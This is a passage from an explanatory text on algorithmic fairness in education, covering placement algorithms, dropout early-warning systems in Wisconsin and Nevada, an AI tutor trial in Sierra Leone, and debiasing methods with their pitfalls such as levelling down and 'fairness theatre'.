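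These estimates come from a single college, and the algorithm still put Black students at a disadvantage in mathematics. But they are good evidence that an algorithm can be fairer than the test it replaces. Whether a college should use an algorithm therefore depends partly on what it would use otherwise. Here the alternative was a cutoff on a single test score, which is also a mechanical rule and worked less well than the algorithm.

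### Accurate placement in a course that doesn't help

The algorithm predicts who will pass the college-level course, not who will benefit from taking the remedial course first, and these can be different people. Suppose a student has a 40 per cent chance of passing if she goes straight in. If she takes the remedial course first, she might get bored, run out of money or leave, so her chance of ever passing might be only 30 per cent. A college with a cut point of 45 per cent would send her to the remedial course and so lower her chance of passing, even though its prediction was accurate.

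To see how common this is, Bergman and colleagues looked at students whom the two methods would have placed differently. For these students, the random assignment in effect decided their course. They used machine learning to estimate how many credits each kind of student would earn after each placement. Only about 10 per cent of students in mathematics and 6 per cent in English seemed to do better with the remedial course. A system that placed students according to benefit would therefore send 90 per cent or more straight to college-level work.

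The estimates are weakest for students whom both methods would have sent to remedial courses, since chance did not decide their placement. Some of them may badly need the help. Credits are also a narrow measure, because a student might learn useful algebra without earning more of them. Still, other studies of students near the cutoff have found broadly similar results, and several found no benefit from remedial courses. Bergman and colleagues suggest redesigning these courses, which seems more useful than finding better ways to decide who must take them.

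A bottom set in an English school differs somewhat from a remedial course, since the pupil pays no tuition and would be studying mathematics anyway. The 2026 study found that low attainers learned about as much in schools with sets as in schools without them. But a school can't defend its bottom set just by showing that it put the right pupils there. Judge Peckham had a similar worry about California's "dead-end" classes. If Ruth's school moves Tom to a lower set, it should be able to say what he will learn there that he wouldn't learn in his current set.

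## Deciding who gets extra support

Instead of moving Tom to a lower set, the school could keep him where he is and give him a tutor. But it has fewer tutors than pupils who could use one. Suppose it has two places this term, each worth an hour a week, and six pupils who might fill them. (The figures are invented.)

| Pupil | Mark now | Chance of leaving school early | Marks gained with a tutor | Fall in chance of leaving with a tutor |
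|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 31 | 40% | 3 | 8 points |
| Amir | 36 | 30% | 4 | 3 points |
| Kofi | 49 | 60% | 5 | 12 points |
| Jade | 52 | 70% | 2 | 1 point |
| Lena | 55 | 10% | 8 | 2 points |
| Ruth | 58 | 5% | 10 | 1 point |

If the school goes by need, meaning how far behind a pupil is now, it picks Tom and Amir. If it goes by risk, it picks Jade and Kofi, who have better marks but often miss school. If it goes by benefit, it picks Ruth and Lena, who would gain the most marks.

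Jade is the most likely of the six to leave, but a tutor would hardly change that, because she wants to earn money for her family. A pupil can be at high risk without the help on offer lowering that risk. Who benefits most also depends on what the school is trying to improve. If it cares more about keeping pupils in school than about marks, Kofi and Tom benefit most.

The school could also treat all six equally by giving each 20 minutes a week or by drawing lots. But 20 minutes may be too little to help anyone, and a lottery might leave out both Tom and Kofi.

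Sometimes the law decides who gets support. If Amir has a disability and a plan that legally entitles him to weekly tutoring, he gets a place however little he gains from it. This protects pupils who make slow progress, whom a school would tend to pass over if it chose pupils by how much they would benefit. It also makes access to support depend heavily on who gets a plan.

Need is the easiest of these to measure, since the school already has the marks. Benefit is the hardest, because the school would have to know how each pupil would do with and without a tutor, and it only sees one of the two. Risk is in between. Schools can't observe it directly, but they can see from old records what kinds of pupils tended to leave, which is probably one reason so many schools go by risk.

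### From records to a warning

An early-warning system searches the records of past students for patterns that connect absences, marks and suspensions with whether they finished school. It uses these patterns to give each current student a risk score. Somebody chooses a threshold, and the system flags every student whose score is above it. A flag can help a student only if a counsellor or teacher acts on it, for example by phoning a parent or arranging tutoring.

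The software can be very simple. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) gives the example of a rule that triggers a warning when a student's average falls below a certain level. Machine learning can find patterns that school leaders haven't noticed, and it can use pooled data from several districts when one is too small to provide enough on its own.

In a survey, about half of American public schools said they had some kind of early-warning system by 2015. The evidence that these systems help is thin. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran a trial in 73 schools, about half of which got a system. After a year, the schools with a system had somewhat less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages. A year is too short to see whether more students graduate.

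### Ten years of warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's system ran for much longer. From 2012 the state gave schools a yearly prediction of each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time, based on more than 40 facts about the student, school and district, including race and family income. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared the predictions for about 215,000 eighth graders (aged around 13) with whether they graduated on time.

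The system was fairly good at ranking students. It gave a randomly chosen student who graduated on time a better score than a randomly chosen student who didn't about 80 per cent of the time. Nearly 97 per cent of the students it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those at moderate risk and just under 70 per cent of those at high risk. The fact that most high-risk students graduated on time isn't necessarily a fault in the system, since about 90 per cent of all students in the state did.

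Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the label helped by comparing students just on either side of the threshold. These students are almost the same, except that those on one side are labelled "high risk" and are supposed to come first for help. If the help works, the labelled students should graduate more often. Their graduation rate was about 5 percentage points higher, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2 to 12, so the data are also consistent with no effect. A 5-point effect would be big, roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The comparison covers only students near the threshold, so it can't show what the label did for those at much higher risk.

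The weak point may have been the last step, helping the students labeled high-risk. The state recommended that schools start with these students, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it gave schools no set instructions on what to do, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. So if the label made no difference, it is impossible to tell whether the help didn't work or students never received it.

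### Would the name of the school have been enough?

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local incomes. They then took the 11 per cent of students whom each model rated least likely to graduate on time, about the share that Wisconsin labelled high risk. Of the students chosen with individual data, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those chosen only by school and district.

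The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters for the state's graduation rate. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each year group, so 11 per cent is about 7,150. If help raises each student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, the state gets about 360 more graduates, whether that chance was 61 or 68 per cent to begin with. Help would be wasted only on students who were almost certain to graduate without it, and neither group contains many of them.

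This argument from benefit rests on the assumption that students in the two groups would respond equally well. Someone who thinks help should go to those at greatest risk still has a reason to prefer individual scores, as does a struggling student at a good school. About 10 per cent of the students in the researchers' test data were outside the school-based high-risk group despite individual scores that put their chance of graduating below 90 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues reply that good schools have fewer such students and more staff time for each. That seems right on average, but each student still depends on somebody noticing them.

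On the other hand, selecting whole schools for support makes it possible to offer things that can't be given to a single student, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. The method works because the state's districts are so segregated by income, and the researchers warn against assuming that it would work in a place like New York City.

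### False alarms

In April 2023 the journalist Todd Feathers reported in The Markup that, according to the state's own analysis, the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students and 18 points higher for Hispanic students than for white students. The system seems to have exaggerated the risk for Black and Hispanic students.

But Perdomo and colleagues found something close to the opposite. Among students whose real graduation rate was 80 per cent, the system predicted a graduation rate of about 35 per cent for white students and about 60 per cent for non-white students. It underestimated both groups' chances, but white students' by more, so a school that offered support in order of predicted risk would reach white students before non-white students who were equally at risk.

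Both findings can be true if the false-alarm rate is the share of *graduates* whom the system had flagged. Suppose it flags 50 of 1,000 white students, of whom 40 graduate, and 400 of 1,000 Black students, of whom 260 graduate. Flagged Black students then graduate less often than flagged white students (65 per cent against 80), so the flag doesn't exaggerate Black students' risk relative to white students'. But if 970 white and 810 Black students graduate in all, 32 per cent of the Black graduates had been flagged, against 4 per cent of the white graduates. The two measures conflicted in the same way in the COMPAS dispute.

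Which finding is more worrying depends on what a flag does. If it brings a good tutor, the non-white students who were equally at risk but further down the list have reason to complain. If it mostly makes teachers expect less, the Black students who were going to graduate anyway have more reason to. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, writes that some students found the labels stigmatising and that educators had not been properly trained to use them. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told her that there may be a civil-rights violation if benefits such as higher graduation rates don't offset the stigma.

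The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, telling districts that it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students.

### Nevada pays by risk

Nevada uses a score to decide how much money a school gets, whereas in Wisconsin a score could at most move a student up a counsellor's list. Nevada used to count pupils as "at risk" if their family income qualified them for free or reduced-price school lunches. In 2023–24 it switched to a score from Infinite Campus, the company whose software holds its school records. The company uses machine learning to turn about 70 facts about each pupil, including marks, attendance, behaviour and family circumstances, into a number from 50 to 150. A low number means a low chance of graduating on time. The score can change daily (Education Week, 2024), but the state uses the one from about 1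 October. Pupils in the lowest fifth count as at risk, and the school receives an extra 35 per cent of the basic per-pupil amount for each of them.

The totals below come from the Nevada Department of Education, and the last column is the money divided by the pupils.

| School year | Measure | Pupils funded as at risk | Money | Per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Low income | 271,618 | $66.9m | $246 |
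| 2023–24 | Risk score | 63,049 | $197.8m | $3,138 |
| 2024–25 | Risk score | 60,727 | $200.1m | $3,294 |

(In 2023–24 another 34,000 or so pupils had low enough scores, but their schools already got more money for them as English learners or special education pupils.)

Nevada tripled its extra funding and, at the same time, cut the number of pupils who qualified for it by more than three quarters. Many districts therefore got more than before but might have received even more under the old measure, which counted all low-income pupils. Dividing the $197.8 million among all 271,618 of those pupils would have provided $728 each. Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, would then have received about $156 million, less than the $165 million it actually got. Schools under the state's charter authority would have received about $15.5 million instead of $9.6 million.

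Mater Academy of Nevada, a charter organisation, went from 1,951 low-income pupils to 45 funded pupils, and its funding fell from $470,000 to $141,000. Renee Fairless, who leads one of its campuses in Las Vegas, complained about the drop in *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*, published in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. Many of her pupils live in poverty. If most of them are likely to graduate, perhaps because the school teaches them well, a measure of risk will exclude them even though a measure of need would include them.

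The state had reasons for the change. The Nevada Commission on School Funding (2024), which advises on the formula, called the lunch measure "overly broad". *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state by the research organisation WestEd, reports that the measure covered 82 per cent of pupils by 2023–24. A measure that includes four in five pupils does little to target money. It also misses some poor teenagers, because families often stop applying for free lunches when their children reach high school.

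### What the critics said

Officials in several schools objected to the fall in numbers. The advocacy group Educate Nevada Now (2024) told the commission that the state had worked backwards from the number of pupils it wanted to fund. This is a fair description of any rule that takes the lowest fifth, because the score ranks pupils but can't determine how many of them need help. A fifth of Nevada's pupils would still count as at risk if all of them became much more likely to graduate, or much less likely.

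Secrecy was another complaint. In January 2025 a state lawmaker asked why Nevada was using an algorithm that the public couldn't inspect (Great Basin Sun, *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*). A principal can't easily explain to a parent why a score of 72 brings in about $3,000 and a score of 73 brings in nothing, though she can explain why a child qualifies for free lunches.

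The pupils who receive the money also change a great deal from year to year. Tanner and colleagues found that 47 per cent of the pupils funded as at risk in one year were no longer in the group the next, mostly because their scores had changed. Under *direct certification*, which counts children whose families already receive certain public benefits, 28 per cent would have left the group. In Washoe County, which includes Reno, the number of funded pupils fell by 36 per cent in a year, compared with 7 per cent under direct certification. As Educate Nevada Now's *HOPE FOR SYSTEMIC SUPPORT FOR AT-RISK STUDENTS REDUCED TO TRIAGE* points out, pupils can lose support just as it begins to work. For example, if a school uses the money to pay someone who gets a boy to come to class every day, his score may rise above the line and the school may lose that funding.

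Tanner and colleagues defend the score as better targeted. They note that pupils with low test results and those in foster care are more likely to count as at risk, which they take as some reason to trust the score. This is weak evidence, because academic performance is one of the score's inputs. Their argument also assumes that the algorithm predicts graduation accurately, which they didn't test. They found that the score puts 46 per cent of Black pupils in the at-risk group, compared with 23 per cent of Hispanic pupils and 9 per cent of white pupils. The at-risk label brings money, so a high rate is not obviously a disadvantage.

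In March 2024 the commission voted to drop the lowest-fifth rule and let the State Board of Education set the number of pupils who get extra support every two years. That requires a change in the law, and in May 2026 the commission still listed it as a possible bill (Nevada Commission on School Funding, 2026). The State Board has been looking at other measures, including chronic absence and direct certification. Direct certification would cover about 140,000 pupils (Nevada Commission on School Funding, 2025). With the same $200 million, each pupil would bring in about $1,400 instead of $3,300, so Nevada would still have to decide whether to help more pupils or spend more on each one.

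### Too many in special education, or too few?

This choice does not arise for pupils who have a legal right to support. American law gives children with disabilities a right to suitable education, so people argue instead about which children schools identify as disabled. Black pupils have long been overrepresented in some categories, such as intellectual disability and emotional disturbance. Many researchers, including Russell Skiba, treat this as a sign that schools identify too many Black children. But in 2015 Paul Morgan and colleagues reported that minority children were less likely to be identified than white children with similar achievement, behaviour and family background. Their study followed a national sample from the start of school to the end of middle school.

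An invented example shows how both can be right about the same schools.

| | Black pupils | Identified | White pupils | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low test scores | 300 | 90 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Other scores | 700 | 21 (3%) | 900 | 36 (4%) |
| All | 1,000 | 111 (11%) | 1,000 | 76 (8%) |

Black pupils are more likely than white pupils to be in special education overall, but less likely than white pupils with similar scores, whether those scores are low or high.

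Skiba and colleagues replied in 2016 that Morgan's conclusion was much too sweeping, because the sample had problems and the pattern varies so much between places and kinds of disability. Comparing Black pupils with white pupils who have equally low scores also hides the school's part in causing those scores if it taught its Black pupils badly. A child who can't read because nobody taught him properly needs better teaching and may not have a disability.

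Morgan's comparison seems more relevant to deciding whether two struggling children get the same help. In 2016, however, the US Department of Education told states to check districts by comparing overall rates. A district in the example could close the gap between its rates by identifying fewer Black pupils, leaving out some who need help. Those pupils would be worse off if special education gave them a good reading specialist, but not if it put them in one of the dead-end classes that Judge Peckham saw in California.

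### When the strongest gain the most

Support can also go to a whole class. In late 2025, Google and Fab AI ran a trial with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 12 schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. They randomly chose half of the mathematics classes in each school and year group to spend two of their four weekly lessons with an AI tutor. The tutor, a feature of Google's Gemini, is meant to ask guiding questions more often than it gives answers. Each pair of pupils shared a device, and the teacher planned the lesson and led a discussion afterwards. The other classes had their usual lessons.

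According to Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), classes with the tutor gained 0.26 standard deviations more over eight weeks, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. That would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. But the effect was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation higher a pupil started. On a straight-line estimate, the effect was about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for a pupil who started one below.

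The trial doesn't quite show that the tutor helped everyone. If the straight-line trend holds at the lower end, the benefit disappears about 1.3 standard deviations below average, and in a typical distribution about 9 per cent of pupils are below that point. Those pupils might have learned as much or more in ordinary lessons. But a straight line is a rough guide that far from the average, and the estimate can't establish that the tutor harmed them.

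Suppose the support helped everyone a little but helped the strongest pupils most. Taking it away for that reason would be levelling down, and people who give priority to the worst off would have no reason to want that either. The wider gap could still harm weaker pupils if they later have to compete with stronger ones for limited places.

Having no tutor is also too weak a comparison. The trial did not test other ways that a school with tablets for two lessons a week could use them. The school could give the weakest pupils more time on the tablets, or have the strongest pupils use the tutor while the teacher sits with the others. Either might produce a smaller average gain but a larger gain for the weakest pupils. People who allocate support by benefit and those who allocate it by need would then disagree about which arrangement is better.

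Google and Fab AI say they want the opposite pattern, with the largest gains for pupils who start behind, and that better AI alone won't produce it. *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education* (Holstein and Doroudi, 2021) gives an earlier example of the same problem. Free online courses are open to anyone, but well-off and well-educated people use them most. But the paper also reports that short exercises that made students feel they belonged helped more people in poorer countries finish such courses. The researchers on the Sierra Leone study suspect that motivation, reading and experience with computers held the weaker pupils back. If reading was a large part of the problem, some pupils may have got little from the tutor even though they were able to learn the mathematics.

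## How debiasing works and what it changes

An early-warning system may find most of the struggling pupils in one group and miss most of them in another. *Debiasing* means changing the data, the training or the output of such a system so that a chosen gap between groups shrinks. The many published methods differ mainly in whether they act before, during or after the software learns from past records.

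### Before, during and after training

Suppose a school trains software on the records of groups A and B from the example of the advanced class. Each group had 100 pupils, and 50 of A's and 35 of B's passed. *Reweighting* makes some records count more than others in training. The weight for pupils with a given group and result is

weight = (pupils in the group × pupils with that result) ÷ (all pupils × pupils in the group with that result)

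The weight for B's pupils who passed is (100 × 85) ÷ (200 × 35) = 1.21, and for A's it is 0.85. Pupils who failed get weights of 0.88 in B and 1.15 in A. The records stay the same, but with these weights 42.5 per cent of each group passes, so the software learns as if group and result were unrelated.

*Data repair* does change the records. One method, which *IFFair* (2025) credits to Feldman and colleagues, adjusts values such as test scores until they have the same distribution in every group, usually keeping the order of pupils within each group. A recent arrival who beats 90 per cent of other arrivals in mathematics then gets the same repaired score as a fluent reader who beats 90 per cent of fluent readers. This is reasonable if slow reading explains the whole gap between the groups. But if the arrivals have also missed some mathematics, the repair hides that gap in their knowledge, and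 software that chooses pupils for tutoring may overlook them.

The school can also add a *fairness penalty* during training. Software normally looks for the settings with the lowest prediction loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. With a penalty, it minimises

total = prediction loss + λ × gap between groups

Suppose one version of the model has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 0.20, and another has a loss of 0.43 and a gap of 0.05. If λ is 0.1, the totals (loss plus λ times the gap) are 0.42 and 0.435, so training favors the first version. If λ is 1, they are 0.60 and 0.48, so it favors the second. The preference switches at λ = 0.2. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a variation in which a second model predicts each person's group from the first model's predictions. Training then adjusts the first model so that its predictions reveal less about the group.

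Finally, the school can leave the model alone and change what it does with the scores. It can lower the threshold for one group, or reverse some of the predictions.

According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), changing the data works with almost any model but often without a strong guarantee about accuracy. Penalties typically achieve the best balance of accuracy and fairness, and changing the output avoids retraining the model. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found that 38 per cent of the projects it examined on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, changed the data and 17 per cent changed the output.

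### What somebody still has to choose

Before using any of these methods, the school has to choose which outcome the software should predict. Kizilcec and Lee, for example, discuss software that predicts applicants' college grades. Grades can reflect unequal access to books or a grader's prejudice as well as what students have learned, but a method that equalises errors takes the grades as correct, just as marking software does.

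The school also has to choose which groups to compare. Besides the usual legal categories, researchers have compared urban with rural students and fast with slow learners. Closing the gap between boys and girls might do nothing for recent arrivals. The school then has to choose which statistical definition of fairness to use when measuring the gap, and because these definitions conflict, closing the gap under one can widen it under another. Finally, it has to choose λ, and so decide how many extra mistakes to accept for a smaller gap.

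The last choice is whether to use group membership at all. If each group has its own threshold, two pupils with the same score can get different decisions. American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, where a rule treats people differently because of a trait such as race, from *disparate impact*, where a neutral rule affects groups unequally. A college that set thresholds by race to reduce disparate impact could therefore face a complaint of disparate treatment.

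Ignoring group membership doesn't make software neutral, because a postcode or first language can reveal much the same thing. A school with no group data also can't measure the gap between groups. *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called FairWISA that infers substitutes for the missing group labels. That might help, but the school would have trouble telling parents which groups the software now treats more fairly.

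### Ten thousand places in El Salvador

Debiasing can work well when people make these choices with a particular programme in mind. Between 2010 and 2016, 15 to 29 per cent of El Salvador's students did not return to school the following year. The education ministry had programmes to help, but not enough money to reach everyone. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, built a model to pick the 10,000 students at highest risk from about 300,000 in the state of San Salvador.

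The share of future dropouts that the model identified differed by as much as 250 per cent between "over-age" students, who are much older than their classmates, and the rest. To fix this, the researchers ranked the students within each group and set a separate threshold for each group, so that the list would include the same share of future dropouts from both. They kept the list at 10,000 students. They chose the thresholds using one year's students and tested them on a later year's.

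The adjustment greatly reduced the gap, and the share of listed students who dropped out changed by less than one percentage point. The researchers got similar results with mental health outreach, housing inspections and appeals for classroom funding.

The debiased lists included only slightly fewer future dropouts, probably in part because the lists were short. When a programme can take only one student in 30, many high-risk students fall just below the cutoff. For example, if it replaces 500 students who have a 61 per cent chance of leaving with 500 who have a 59 per cent chance, it reaches only 10 fewer future dropouts. The difference could be larger with a longer list, or if the model predicted much less accurately for one group.

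This is good evidence that fairness doesn't always require giving up much accuracy. The researchers tested only the predictions, so the result doesn't show whether the programmes kept anyone in school. Because the list stayed the same length, each student the adjustment added displaced another.

### Six adjustments in Ontario

Rodolfa and colleagues had built their own model and could use group labels and past outcomes to set its thresholds. Many colleges buy an early-warning system and can't inspect or change its model. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, studied what such a college could do by adjusting the system's output.

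The researchers used 168,550 records of first-semester students at a public college in Ontario, Canada. They trained a model to predict, from facts known at enrolment, which students would finish their programme in the time allowed. They then treated the model as a black box and tried six published methods of adjusting its predictions. They used about half the records to train the model, a quarter to calibrate it and set up the adjustments, and the other 42,138 for testing.

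In their tables, a "positive" is a student the system predicts will succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student it misses, and no adviser is likely to contact her. A false negative is a student who would have succeeded anyway but takes up an adviser's time.

The researchers first calibrated the model to make its probabilities trustworthy. The calibrated model flagged fewer students. It missed 56 per cent of struggling international students, up from 41 per cent, and 44 per cent of struggling domestic students, up from 37 per cent. The gap between the two groups therefore widened from 4 to 12 percentage points before the researchers tried any of the six methods.

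The next table shows the researchers' results when they used each method to reduce gaps between domestic and international students. The first figure in each pair is for domestic students.

| Adjustment | Struggling students missed | All students flagged | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after calibration) | 44% / 56% | 24% / 8% | – |
| One new threshold for everyone | 50% / 56% | 21% / 8% | 942 |
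| A separate correction for each group | 44% / 56% | 24% / 8% | 0 |
| Changing close calls according to group | 38% / 58% | 29% / 8% | 1,141 |
| Reversing predictions with a high "bias score" | 44% / 55% | 24% / 9% | 76 |
| Replacing predictions that seem to depend on group | 44% / 77% | 24% / 4% | 706 |
| Separate thresholds that flag about half of each group | 16% / 9% | 53% / 56% | 15,485 |

Two of the methods widened the gap because they needed to be told which group was disadvantaged, and the researchers had set them up to assume it was the smallest one. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 92 per cent of them, compared with 76 per cent of domestic students. One of the two methods then predicted success for another 706 international students. The published figures imply that about four in five of these students did not succeed. The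 method was designed to treat a prediction of success as a benefit, but such a prediction does not help a struggling student if it takes her off an adviser's list.

The researchers ran both methods again, this time treating the group with the lower rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. The method that changes close calls now narrowed the gap in that rate from about 16 points to 9. The share of struggling students who were missed fell from 56 to 46 per cent among international students but rose from 44 to 50 per cent among domestic students. The other method changed nothing. The researchers point out that a low rate of predicted success doesn't prove that a group is disadvantaged either.

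### Equal figures and missed students

The last method in the table came closest to equal rates for the two groups. It also missed far fewer struggling students than any other method, because it flagged more than half the students at the college. Before the adjustments, the system flagged roughly 8 to 25 per cent of students, depending on the group, and the researchers think this is about what advisers can handle. With 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, flagging half would give each adviser 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

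This is partly because the researchers chose to set the target at half, though. A college could instead flag about 18 per cent of each group without changing the total number of flags. But the study's figures imply that about a third of domestic students struggled, compared with about a sixth of international students. Flagging both groups at the same rate would move adviser time away from the group with more need, and it is hard to see why fairness would require that.

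The results for gender are more troubling. The bias-score method had to make the system recognise successful students at rates within five percentage points of each other across gender groups. The system already recognised 97 per cent of successful women and 93 per cent of successful men, but only 67 per cent of successful students whose gender was listed as unknown, a group of 42 in the test data. The method raised all three rates above 99 per cent by predicting success for nearly everyone. As a result, the system missed 84 per cent of struggling women, up from 56 per cent, and 73 per cent of struggling men, up from 41 per cent.

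A manager who looked only at the equal opportunity figures would see a big improvement. McConvey and colleagues use the term *fairness theatre* for adjustments that make the measures on a college's dashboard look fair while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. They don't mean that anyone intends to deceive. Some students did benefit, since fewer successful ones were flagged needlessly, but the system became much worse at finding struggling students, which is its purpose.

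The term "theatre" fits some of the results better than others. Three of the methods left the predictions unchanged for at least one of the three traits tested (age, gender and residency), which is disappointing but isn't theatre. The methods that assumed the smaller group was disadvantaged made a mistake that a careful analyst could have found by checking the figures for each group.

The study also has limits that make it better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. It covers one college and only simulates the position of a customer. The researchers built their own model and can't tell how closely its predictions match those of the system the college uses, so they don't expect the exact percentages to hold elsewhere. They also had to adapt several methods. They counted students who transferred or ran out of money as unsuccessful, and they had no record of who had received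 help. They had no data on race or disability, and the smallest gender group had only 42 students, too few for reliable estimates.

### When the method doesn't do what its name suggests

In *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models*, Stinar and Bosch tried four debiasing methods on Texas state test results from a dataset covering over five million students. Measures of fairness improved by 22 per cent on average, but the results varied widely. Reweighting cut the gap in predicted pass rates from 62 points to 11 with one kind of model, while a method that adjusts the model's output widened the gap from 11 points to 48 with another.

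The predictions also became nearly useless. The original models ranked a student who passed above one who failed 58 to 62 per cent of the time, and the adjusted models did so 38 to 53 per cent of the time. Drawing lots would do so 50 per cent of the time and would equalize error rates just as well.

The Texas data were a poor test, however. Each record listed at most one demographic fact, so a student might appear as female or as Asian but not both. Data repair moved some students from the "female" group to the "Asian" group, a mistake that better records might have prevented. The more general worry is that these methods change the data or predictions about particular students, some of whom may then miss support they need.

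A fairness penalty can also have no detectable effect. *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) used data from the Open University, a British distance-learning university, to predict which students would fail or drop out. Its system had a setting that ran from 0, for the best predictions, to 1, for the least bias. Moving the setting from 0 to 1 made no statistically significant difference to the gap in error rates.

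The researchers suspect that something went wrong in training, perhaps because the parts of the system needed to learn at different speeds. Another design might work. But a company that tells a school it has added a fairness penalty hasn't shown that any gap is smaller, so the school should ask for each group's error rates with and without the penalty.

### Levelling down by algorithm

A method may close the gap between groups by making one group worse off and helping nobody. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many fairness methods do this because their designers usually define the task as shrinking the gap while losing as little accuracy as possible.

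An invented example shows why this leads to levelling down. Suppose a system finds 80 of 100 struggling girls but only 60 of 100 struggling boys, because the school's records contain less useful information about the boys. To find 20 more struggling boys, it would have to flag another 120 boys, of whom 100 would be doing fine. That would correct 20 mistakes and add 100, a net increase of 80. It could instead stop flagging 25 girls, of whom 20 are struggling. That would add 20 mistakes and correct 5, a net increase of 15. Both changes close the gap, but a method designed to lose as little accuracy as possible will choose the second, so the school will miss 20 more struggling girls and find no more struggling boys.

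Mittelstadt and colleagues use cancer screening to illustrate levelling down, which means making groups equal by making one worse off. If software misses more cancers in one group of patients than in another, a hospital could equalise the rates by missing more cancers in the second group, which would harm that group without helping the first. They also tested methods from two fairness toolkits and found levelling down in practice.

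The argument from positional goods does little to support this kind of levelling down, because the boys do not seem to gain when a counsellor fails to notice that a girl is about to drop out.

Taking places from one group to give them to another is different. If the system found 70 struggling girls and 70 struggling boys, 10 girls would lose help and 10 boys would gain it. El Salvador's adjustment worked roughly like this. The girls who lost their places could still object, but the school could cite the boys who benefited as a reason.

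Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equal rates with *minimum rates*. A school might require its system to find at least 75 per cent of struggling pupils in every group. The school could not meet the requirement for boys by missing more girls, so the system would have to find 15 more boys. At six flags for each boy it finds, that means 90 more flags for staff to follow up. If the school's counsellors have no time left, it can move only a few flags from girls to boys before the rate for girls falls below 75 per cent too. It would then need more counsellors or better information about the boys, perhaps from their teachers.

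## What a debiased system leaves undecided

Suppose a company solves all of these problems in a product that Ruth's school is thinking of buying. The software uses laptop cameras to track pupils' eyes and faces, and alerts the teacher when somebody stops paying attention. It rates each pupil once a minute. In every group, pupils are inattentive a fifth of the time, and the software flags 90 per cent of the inattentive minutes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the attentive ones.

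In a 50-minute lesson, the average pupil is inattentive for 10 minutes and attentive for 40. The software flags 9 of the 10 inattentive minutes and 2 of the 40 attentive ones, so about 82 per cent of its flags are correct. These figures are the same for boys and girls, rich and poor, recent arrivals and everyone else. Because the base rates are equal, the software can meet demographic parity, predictive parity and equalised odds all at once.

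Real products may be much worse than the imaginary software. Eynon, in *Algorithmic bias and discrimination through digitalization in education*, reports doubts about whether software can measure concentration or emotion from faces at all, and notes that the training data tend to favour the expressions of white Westerners. The imaginary software has no such gap between groups, so any remaining problem with it must have another cause.

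### Treating everyone equally badly

With five lessons a day, each pupil gets about ten false flags daily, or 1,900 in a 190-day school year. Giving every pupil the same number of false flags does not seem to justify them.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks a similar question about COMPAS, the reoffending tool. Would it have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap? People could still object to jailing somebody for a crime he hasn't committed, or to using a score that he can't challenge. These objections are about what the state owes any defendant, however it treats the others. The argument for schools goes like this:

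- A school owes each pupil some things, whatever other pupils get.
- The usual statistical definitions of fairness only compare groups.
- So a system can satisfy those definitions and still deny every pupil something the school owes her.

The premise about what schools owe is hard to deny, and pupils relied on something like it when they complained about England's 2020 grades. The premise about statistics is true of the usual definitions of fairness but not of every formal standard. A school could, for example, set a limit of one false flag per pupil per week, which doesn't compare pupils with each other. The argument therefore shows that comparisons aren't enough, but it doesn't rule out other numerical standards.

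Price might reply that fairness is inherently comparative, so treating everyone equally badly is wrong but not unfair. This is largely a dispute about a word. If he agrees with Lowe that the school shouldn't buy the software, it matters little whether he calls the software unfair. But he then has to accept that a fair system can still be bad to use.

Narayanan goes further and calls it a category error to treat fairness as a statistical property of an algorithm, because fairness depends on the whole arrangement of rules, staff and software that makes the decision. This seems too strong if it means that the statistics are irrelevant, since a biased algorithm is a good reason to expect unfair decisions from the whole arrangement. Narayanan himself accepts that fairness measures can be useful diagnostics.

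Narayanan's best example is hiring software. Some employers make applicants answer questions on video or play a game that tests how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. One product gave the same video a much higher score when somebody digitally added a bookshelf behind the applicant. Narayanan argues that such software demeans applicants even if its scores are equally arbitrary for every group. Employers mostly use it for jobs such as retail and call-centre work, so the harm falls mainly on people with lower incomes. An audit of a single product can't reveal this, because it compares only the people the product scores. Similarly, if only schools in poor areas bought the attention software, every comparison within those schools could still show equal results.

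### Accurate about the wrong thing

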